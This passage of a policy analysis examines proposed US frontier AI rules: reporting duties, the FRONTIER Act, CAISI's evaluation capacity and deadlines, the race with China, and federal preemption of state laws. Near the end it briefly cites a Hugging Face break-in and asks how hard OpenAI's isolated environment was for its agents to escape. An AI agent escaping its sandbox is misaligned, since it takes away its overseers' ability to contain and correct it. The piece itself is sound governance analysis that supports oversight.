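Khan also questions whether private auditors are necessary. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them all. That might be quicker than building an industry of private auditors, and companies would not be paying the people who assess them.

Anthropic's support for regulation is consistent with Sacks's account, but also with a sincere belief that its models are dangerous. Its proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own releases, which is a serious risk to take just to keep out startups. Legislators can judge the rules without knowing Anthropic's motives, by looking at who has to follow them and who writes the tests.

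### Keeping the rules up to date

A report that is valuable this year may be routine in two years. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have a narrow power to change what companies must report. They would base the duty on whether information is likely to change officials' understanding of a risk, for instance because it is unexpected, shows advanced skill in biology or hacking, or reveals that a safeguard failed. The law could impose light duties for many such events and reserve its most demanding requirements for the worst ones.

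A flexible definition is harder for companies to plan around, and an agency that can rewrite its own rules is open to pressure from the companies it regulates. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons for the final version. Khan considers this process a protection against capture, but it can be slow. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents they must report.

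The FRONTIER Act sets 180-day deadlines for its main rules, which should help. But under the bill, the Under Secretary may raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending. The Under Secretary must take improvements in efficiency into account, yet those improvements are a reason to lower the computation threshold. The bill would be more useful if it allowed that threshold to move in both directions.

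### Whether reporting helps rivals catch up

Cruz described AI as an economic and ideological race with China when he objected to Warner's bill. Warner has said that the United States can make AI safer without losing that race, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). They may partly be talking about different kinds of rules. Writing a quarterly report takes some staff time but lets a company keep training and releasing models, while a compulsory wait can reduce its lead.

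The best downloadable models are Chinese. If they are six to seven months behind the best closed models, as Epoch AI estimated for cyber skill, delaying a release by 45 days would give up 21% to 25% of the closed models' lead, and delaying it by 90 days would give up 42% to 49%. These are upper limits for a single model, because a company can let the government test while it finishes its own testing. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait would delay a model's use in research rather than its release, and staff could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. But the wait would apply to every new generation, so the delays could add up.

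Amodei accepts part of Cruz's argument. He rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks companies now need to slow down enough to develop AI safely. He would combine slower progress with export controls on chips and with Chinese cooperation on safety. The White House has taken a small step toward such cooperation by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

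Reporting can also protect a country's lead. A government that knows about a powerful model can help its developer guard it, and a successful theft could damage that lead much more than a 45-day delay would. This argument is stronger for early, confidential reports than for long waits.

### What a report achieves if nobody can act on it

Compulsory reporting may mislead the public if the office that receives the reports has no one who understands them. A company that has filed a report can say that the government knows about its model, and people may conclude that somebody has checked it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay with a state agency that has limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit.

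Kolt and colleagues say that, besides security, a recipient of reports needs technical competence, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. Each existing body lacks at least one of these three. Cal OES receives summaries about internal use but can't inspect a model. CAISI has technical experts but can't compel a company to hand over a model or withhold it from sale.

OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI a compulsory role, but Khan argues that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI can carry it out. If CAISI misses a deadline, the company may release its model, so the rule is weakest when CAISI has the most work. Khan estimates from the House draft that CAISI would get roughly $100 million a year. Running the tests would use little of that. The harder problems are competing with AI companies for staff and building computer systems for classified work.

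A review deadline can pass before the agency finishes its evaluations. Suppose CAISI has three teams, each evaluation takes one team 30 days, and the deadline is 45 days. If six companies each submit a model in the same week, the teams finish three evaluations on day 30 and the other three on day 60. If permission is automatic after the deadline, three models can go on sale without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, and 15 days would be enough to finish all six. Companies would reasonably want a firm limit on extensions, since an agency that could keep extending the deadline could block a model without justifying the decision.

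Under the blueprint, even a finished evaluation would not stop a release. The company would have to publish the findings and explain its response, and courts could hold it liable for severe harm. Khan thinks this works for most risks but not for the worst ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This process is much clearer than the one behind the June export controls on Anthropic's models, and it partly answers Cruz's complaint that Warner's bill gave the Commerce Department too much power without a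 role for "independent judges". The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on such grounds.

The standard that verifiers would apply is less reassuring, because a company would pass if it had reduced a model's risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. A model that might cure many diseases could therefore pass with a higher chance of catastrophe than a less useful one. Two verifiers could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they disagreed about its benefits.

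Officials also need the power to investigate, because a short report leaves out much of what they need to know. After the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that no existing state law would have made OpenAI answer, including how hard its isolated environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and whether similar incidents had happened before. A law could list some of these questions in advance, but officials will think of others only after an incident. California's experience with OpenAI suggests that the power should come with deadlines and a quick way to enforce them.

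### State and federal duties

Cruz calls state AI laws a "burgeoning patchwork" and wants federal standards to address them. So far, though, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar. The bigger weakness of the state laws is that reports about national security go to state agencies, which Arnold and Llerena say often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with them.

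The proposals differ on how much state law Congress should replace. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois as the targets, so the bar appears meant to reach existing laws too. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for "surgical" preemption that leaves states free to regulate subjects such as child safety. Anthropic wants Congress to override state safety laws only if the federal law is at least as strict.

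Khan worries most about timing, because Congress can cancel a state law in a day, while CAISI may need years to develop reliable tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers that already count as large would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If the ban on state rules took effect immediately, SB 53's duties could end up to a year before the federal ones replaced them. During that time, a company could start using several new models internally without having to report to the state or federal government.

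Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one is working. Companies would then file one federal report instead of three versions of the same report. States could still keep track of the models, because the FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and sue companies that break the rules.
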